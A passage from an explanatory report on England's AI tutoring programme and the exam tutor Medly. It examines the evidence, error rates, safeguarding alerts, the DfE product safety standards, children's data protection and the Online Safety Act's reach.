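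A public standard could also help pupils who never use a government-funded tool. Companies already sell AI tutors to families, and parents have little besides reviews and surveys to judge them by. If the standard is demanding, suppliers will have to improve their products before they can sell to schools, and families may get the same improvements. The programme costs little for a government programme, and Acland-Hood told MPs, "If it does not work, we will not do it".

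### Researchers' doubts about the evidence

When ministers announced the programme, they cited the Education Endowment Foundation's five-month figure for one-to-one tuition. Chantler-Hicks points out that this figure comes from tutoring by adults. Becky Francis, who heads the foundation, said that evidence on AI tutoring "is in its infancy". In June, the foundation opened its £2.5 million fund to fill an "urgent evidence gap" on how AI affects learning, according to *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning* (Kenney, 2026). DSIT awarded the tutoring contracts the following week.

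POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, also found little robust evidence on AI in teaching, especially from English schools. In December, the researchers who compared AI and human maths tutors called the evidence base "lacking", according to Tes.

The research is still worth doing despite these doubts, because it is how the evidence will improve. The doubts are a better argument against setting a national date in advance. Acland-Hood's promise to stop if the tools don't work will be harder to keep once ministers have told schools to expect them in 2027. Supporters also have conditions. Francis wants AI tutoring to follow what pupils are learning in class, and Susannah Hardyman, who runs the education charity Impetus, sees most potential where human tutors and teachers stay involved. The Tutors' Association has concerns about supervision.

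### Has the public had a say?

Ben Williamson, an education researcher (not the Williamson who wrote Ofqual's paper on marking), makes a different objection in an analysis of three years of English policy on AI in schools, published in August 2026. Downes (2026), in *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*, quotes its main argument, which is that the government first built prototypes, then began pilots, and expects to finish by spreading one standard model of AI tutoring across the country. The government plans each step on the assumption that the next will follow, so the policy leaves little room to ask whether schools should have AI tutors at all. Williamson thinks AI is contested enough to deserve "wider democratic deliberation" before a standard model is adopted nationally. He also argues that the process locks in a model shaped by the industry, according to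 Dawson College's summary.

The contracts support part of this. Companies that hope to sell AI tutors are helping to write the standard for them, and will naturally favour features they already have or can easily build. Teachers are also involved, but their role is to improve the tools. Parents and pupils have no comparable role in the published plans.

Williamson's criticism is weaker if it implies that nobody outside government can question the policy. The Commons Education Committee began an inquiry into AI and education technology in February 2026, and the findings in the Reading Room will be open to companies outside the programme. But ministers invited bids two months after the inquiry began. A public debate would be most useful between the end of the contracts in March 2027 and the decision to buy, when people could argue about actual results, but the current timetable leaves very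 little time for one.

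## What are the risks for pupils, and who checks?

A pupil who revises with Medly at home may go weeks without an adult seeing any of the conversation, which makes most possible problems more serious. The government has safety standards for AI products in schools, but they do not bind a company that sells to families. Data protection law applies to Medly, but the Online Safety Act probably doesn't yet.

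### A wrong explanation, with nobody to correct it

If the tutor wrongly tells the chemistry pupil from earlier that 250 cm³ is 2.5 litres, the pupil will get a concentration of 0.04 instead of 0.40. They have no reason to doubt it, because they didn't understand units in the first place. In a classroom, another pupil would probably get a different answer and the teacher would correct the mistake.

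Mistakes like this are probably rare. In the UK trial of Google's LearnLM, teachers found about one factual error in every 720 draft messages. At that rate, a pupil who gets 15 messages an hour from the tutor would see about one error in every 48 hours of revision. But Medly reports nearly one million messages a day, and if its tutor sends half of them, the same rate would produce almost 700 errors daily. Medly does not appear to have published an error rate. The trial covered only maths, where errors are easier to define than in English or history.

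### What if a pupil writes something alarming?

Pupils may tell a chatbot things they haven't told anyone else. A pupil might mention self-harm while explaining why they haven't revised, or describe violence at home in an English story. Schools call protecting children from harm "safeguarding", and each school in England has a designated safeguarding lead, a senior member of staff who decides how to respond to such reports.

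Creative writing is especially hard for software to judge. In the sample story from Medly's marking study, a visitor who looks thinner than before steps into the dark and whispers, "some consequences follow you home." Fox and colleagues present it as an ordinary exam answer, and it almost certainly is one. A teacher who knew the pupil could judge that more easily than a filter could.

False alarms are also a problem at Medly's scale. If pupils send half a million messages a day, a filter that wrongly flags one in a thousand would produce 500 false alarms a day. Trained staff would have to read them all and decide whom to contact, possibly without knowing the child's school. One school's year group of 180 using the tutor for an hour would produce about three false alarms, which a safeguarding lead could manage.

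According to *AI tutoring and safeguarding* by Third Space Learning, a supplier to schools, the company records and transcribes every session with its voice tutor, Skye, which automatically flags safeguarding concerns for review. Medly has mentioned "safety mechanisms" in its system, but the FAQ on its home page in December 2025 did not cover safeguarding.

### Could a pupil come to rely on the tutor emotionally?

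Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, reports that eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, and that some children turn to them for companionship (*Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026).

Pupils are less likely to treat an exam tutor as a companion than an app designed to be one, because the conversation keeps returning to schoolwork. But Medly says pupils preparing for exams use its tutor for about an hour a day, often during the most stressful months of their school lives. One reviewer on its home page praises the AI's "words of encouragement", and another likes having no limit on chat time. Neither review is a sign of unhealthy reliance, and there appears to be no published research on such reliance among Medly's users.

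### What do the government's safety standards require?

The DfE first published its product safety standards for schools and colleges in England, *Generative AI* (2025), in January 2025. An update on 19 January 2026 added standards on pupils' cognitive and emotional development. The table compares the main expectations for a tutor with public information about Medly:

| Area | What the standards expect | Public information about Medly |
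|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Block harmful material throughout a conversation, including in images and misspelt words, and adjust the filter for age and needs | "Safety mechanisms", without details |
| Monitoring | Record prompts and replies, and alert staff to harmful searches and possible disclosures | Medly has a teacher dashboard, but its home page did not mention alerts |
| Thinking | Start with hints, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt | Reviews describe hints, but an older page advertised "instant answers" |
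| Emotional development | Avoid human-like characters and phrases such as "I think", and set time limits that pupils can't bypass | A reviewer says chat time is unlimited |
| Pupils' work | Get a parent's permission before using under-18s' work to train models or develop products | Medly used 32,534 answers in its marking study, and the paper does not mention permission |
| Marketing | Support claims with "robust and transparent evidence" | The 74% claim comes from an unpublished survey |

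The monitoring standards matter most for a child who confides in the software. Before activating a product, the supplier should confirm the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead, who receives high-risk alerts within an agreed time. The software should check for signs of distress, such as mentions of self-harm, repeated refusals to end a session or a jump in night-time use, and always direct the pupil to human help. Some of these signs will be hard to interpret in May, when many healthy pupils revise late into the night.

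*Generative AI* says that a product should describe itself by its function, avoid flattery and not try to build a personal relationship with pupils. It should also remind them that AI can't replace people, for example by suggesting that they ask a classmate or teacher. Many AI tutors would have to change how they talk to pupils to follow this advice.

When a pupil reaches the hard time limit, the software should end the session and stay locked until a teacher or administrator resets it. That seems sensible for a 13-year-old's homework, but it would infuriate a Year 11 pupil halfway through a mock paper. Teachers can override the limit if they record a reason. The standards don't give parents this power because they are written for settings where a school is in charge.

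Teachers should also see how long each pupil uses the product and how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them. They should see how much personal information a pupil shares, but not the information itself. This is a reasonable compromise between safety and privacy, although serious alerts will need enough detail for the safeguarding lead to act.

Suppliers are responsible for providing evidence that they meet the standards, and schools have to judge whether it is good enough. Many schools may struggle to do so. Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026) reported that MPs heard in September 2026 that school leaders were finding it hard to respond to the growth of AI. The DfE is also still working out how to illustrate its standards. University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites imagined examples for a website that will explain what the standards mean in practice.

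### Do the standards bind a company that sells to families?

The standards are guidance, mainly for suppliers to schools and colleges, and several of them would not work at home, where there is no safeguarding lead. Schools can still influence what families buy. One parent writes in a review on Medly's home page that their daughter's English teacher recommended it. But a teacher's recommendation does not give the pupil a school account or the school any alerts.

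Medly does have to meet the standards in its work for the Pioneers Programme, because the UK government made them a condition of taking part. The government also promised that pupils' work would not train AI models without parental permission. Medly could reassure parents by giving every account the same protections, with alerts going to a parent instead of a school. Or it could end up with two versions, so that a Year 10 pupil might have alerts and time limits when logged in through school, but neither on a family subscription the same evening.

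### What does data protection law require?

UK data protection law applies whether a school or a family pays for Medly. Pupils' answers, their conversations and the software's estimates of their weak topics or motivation are all personal data if Medly can link them to a particular child.

Medly needs a lawful basis, meaning a reason the law recognises, for each use of this data. One basis is consent. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, says in *Children and the UK GDPR* that children can consent to an online service themselves from the age of 13. For younger children, a company relying on consent must get it from somebody with parental responsibility. Another basis is "legitimate interest", which the ICO considers likely to be the relevant one for AI products that children use, according to *Generative AI*. A company relying on it doesn't have to ask permission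 first, but must weigh its own purpose against the child's interests and rights.

The ICO also says children need specific protection when a company uses their data for marketing or to build profiles of them, and it advises against fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a child. A practice mark is not that kind of decision, but a school might be making one if it relied on Medly's marks alone to put a pupil in the Foundation tier.

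The ICO produced its children's code as a duty under the Data Protection Act 2018, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The code covers online services that under-18s are likely to use, so it also protects 16-year-olds who can consent for themselves. Under the code, companies should put the child's best interests first, collect no more data than they need and set privacy to high by default. They should keep profiling off unless they have a compelling reason. Medly has a good reason to track weak topics, since pupils sign up for that, but this would not justify profiling them for advertisers. The code is not a separate law, but the ICO takes it into account when deciding whether a company has broken data protection law.

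### What has Medly published about pupils' data?

Medly AI's *Cookie Policy*, last updated in July 2025, says the service is for users aged 13 and over, the age at which children can consent for themselves. The App Store listing rates the app 4+, but that rating describes the app's content, not the minimum age for an account.

The policy lists 23 cookies and similar trackers, 13 of them for advertising. Ten of those work with TikTok or Snapchat, and the other three with Meta or Google. They collect information such as page views and responses to adverts, but nothing in the policy suggests that they collect pupils' conversations with the tutor. The text still contains bracketed drafting notes, so the version on the live site may differ.

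Medly needs the user's agreement before it sets these trackers. Medly AI's *Cookie Policy* (2025), an earlier version of the policy, said the "Accept all" and "Reject all" buttons would be the same size, making it as easy to refuse as to agree. But a 13-year-old can press "Accept all" without asking a parent, and Medly may not ask again for a year. Even if this is lawful, it is an uncomfortable way to advertise an education product to children.

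MyEdSpace's *Terms and Conditions* require a parent or guardian to sign up anyone under 18. Medly invites pupils on its home page to start free without a credit card, so they don't need a parent to pay at the start.

Medly has also used pupils' work for research. In its marking study, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic marked answers from its mock exams, so the answers probably passed through those companies' systems. Fox and colleagues also made part of the benchmark public, but do not mention consent or anonymisation in their paper. Medly may have handled both properly, and an answer about factor trees is unlikely to identify anybody once the name is removed. But an essay can include details of a pupil's life, and Fox and colleagues should have explained how Medly dealt with such details. This will matter more if Medly trains its planned marking model on the same kind of work.

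The cookie policy refers readers to Medly's privacy policy and terms of use for most other matters. Before subscribing, parents should check those documents for the answers to four questions:

- Does a pupil under 18 need a parent's agreement to open an account?
- Does Medly train models on pupils' answers or conversations, and can a family refuse?
- Which outside AI companies receive them, and how long do they keep them?
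- Who reads an alarming message, and whom does that person contact?

Medly has a data protection officer, who should be able to help with anything the documents leave unclear.

### Does the Online Safety Act cover AI tutors?

The Act covers some AI tutors, but probably not Medly's. The online safety minister, Ian Murray, explained in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026) that the Act places duties on search services and on services where users share content with each other. A chatbot comes under the Act if it searches the live internet or lets users share content, but not if it only generates its own replies. Medly mentions neither feature in its public descriptions of its exam tutor.

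The government is trying to close this gap, which has already limited Ofcom in a much larger case. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images created by the chatbot Grok, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to extend the rules.

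On 8 December 2026, the government opened a consultation on how to use that power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the consultation does not cover whether to extend the rules. The government proposes a new category of AI services that Ofcom would oversee. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Ofcom could then fine a company that breaks the rules up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company as small as Medly, the maximum fine would almost certainly be £18 million, about three times what it raised in August.

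Even so, the change would not address most of an AI tutor's risks. The proposals concern illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and messages that encourage suicide. They would not cover a tutor that explains chemistry badly or keeps a lonely pupil talking for hours, because neither is illegal. The announcement also doesn't mention any duty to tell an adult when a child asks a chatbot for help.

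### Does "homework support" answer the tutors' objection?

The Tutors' Association, which represents more than 1,500 individual tutors and 500 corporate members, raised the problem of supervision in June 2026. Its vice-president, Carl Morris, told Kenney there was "no guarantee that an educator will be in the loop" when a child uses the government's planned tools. Teachers are helping to design the tools, but Morris said this was not the same as having an educator involved in the learning. The association's president, John Nichols, said one teacher couldn't check every interaction in detail, and called for protections in case a child reveals a safeguarding concern to the AI. The association also wants smaller tests before a national rollout, particularly because the programme is aimed at disadvantaged pupils.

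Tutors have a commercial interest in this argument, but many teachers also have doubts. In a National Education Union survey that Schools Week reported in April, 14% of members in English state schools supported the AI tutoring policy and 49% disagreed with it.

The DfE's position, as Acland-Hood told MPs, is that AI tutors would complement teacher-led lessons by helping with homework. This is a good answer to people who fear that software will replace teachers, but it does not address Morris's concern, because a teacher is least likely to be present when a pupil is doing homework. The supervised tests in schools could show that the tools work well in a classroom and still miss problems that arise when a pupil uses them alone at home at night.

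A better reply to the association is that pupils have always done homework alone, and many already use general chatbots. A textbook can't detect that a child is in distress. An AI tutor that alerts the school to a serious message could be safer than either a textbook or a general chatbot. An adult needs to find out quickly when something goes wrong, but doesn't have to watch every session.

The DfE's standards would largely address this if suppliers followed them. But a safeguarding lead may not read an alert sent late in the evening or during the holidays, when many pupils revise. Medly held its 2025 mock exam week in the Easter break. Schools and suppliers need to agree who responds at those times. For a family subscription, that person would have to be a parent or somebody at Medly. A parent could ask to read the conversations, but a 16-year-old might reasonably object, and might stop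 telling the tutor anything important.
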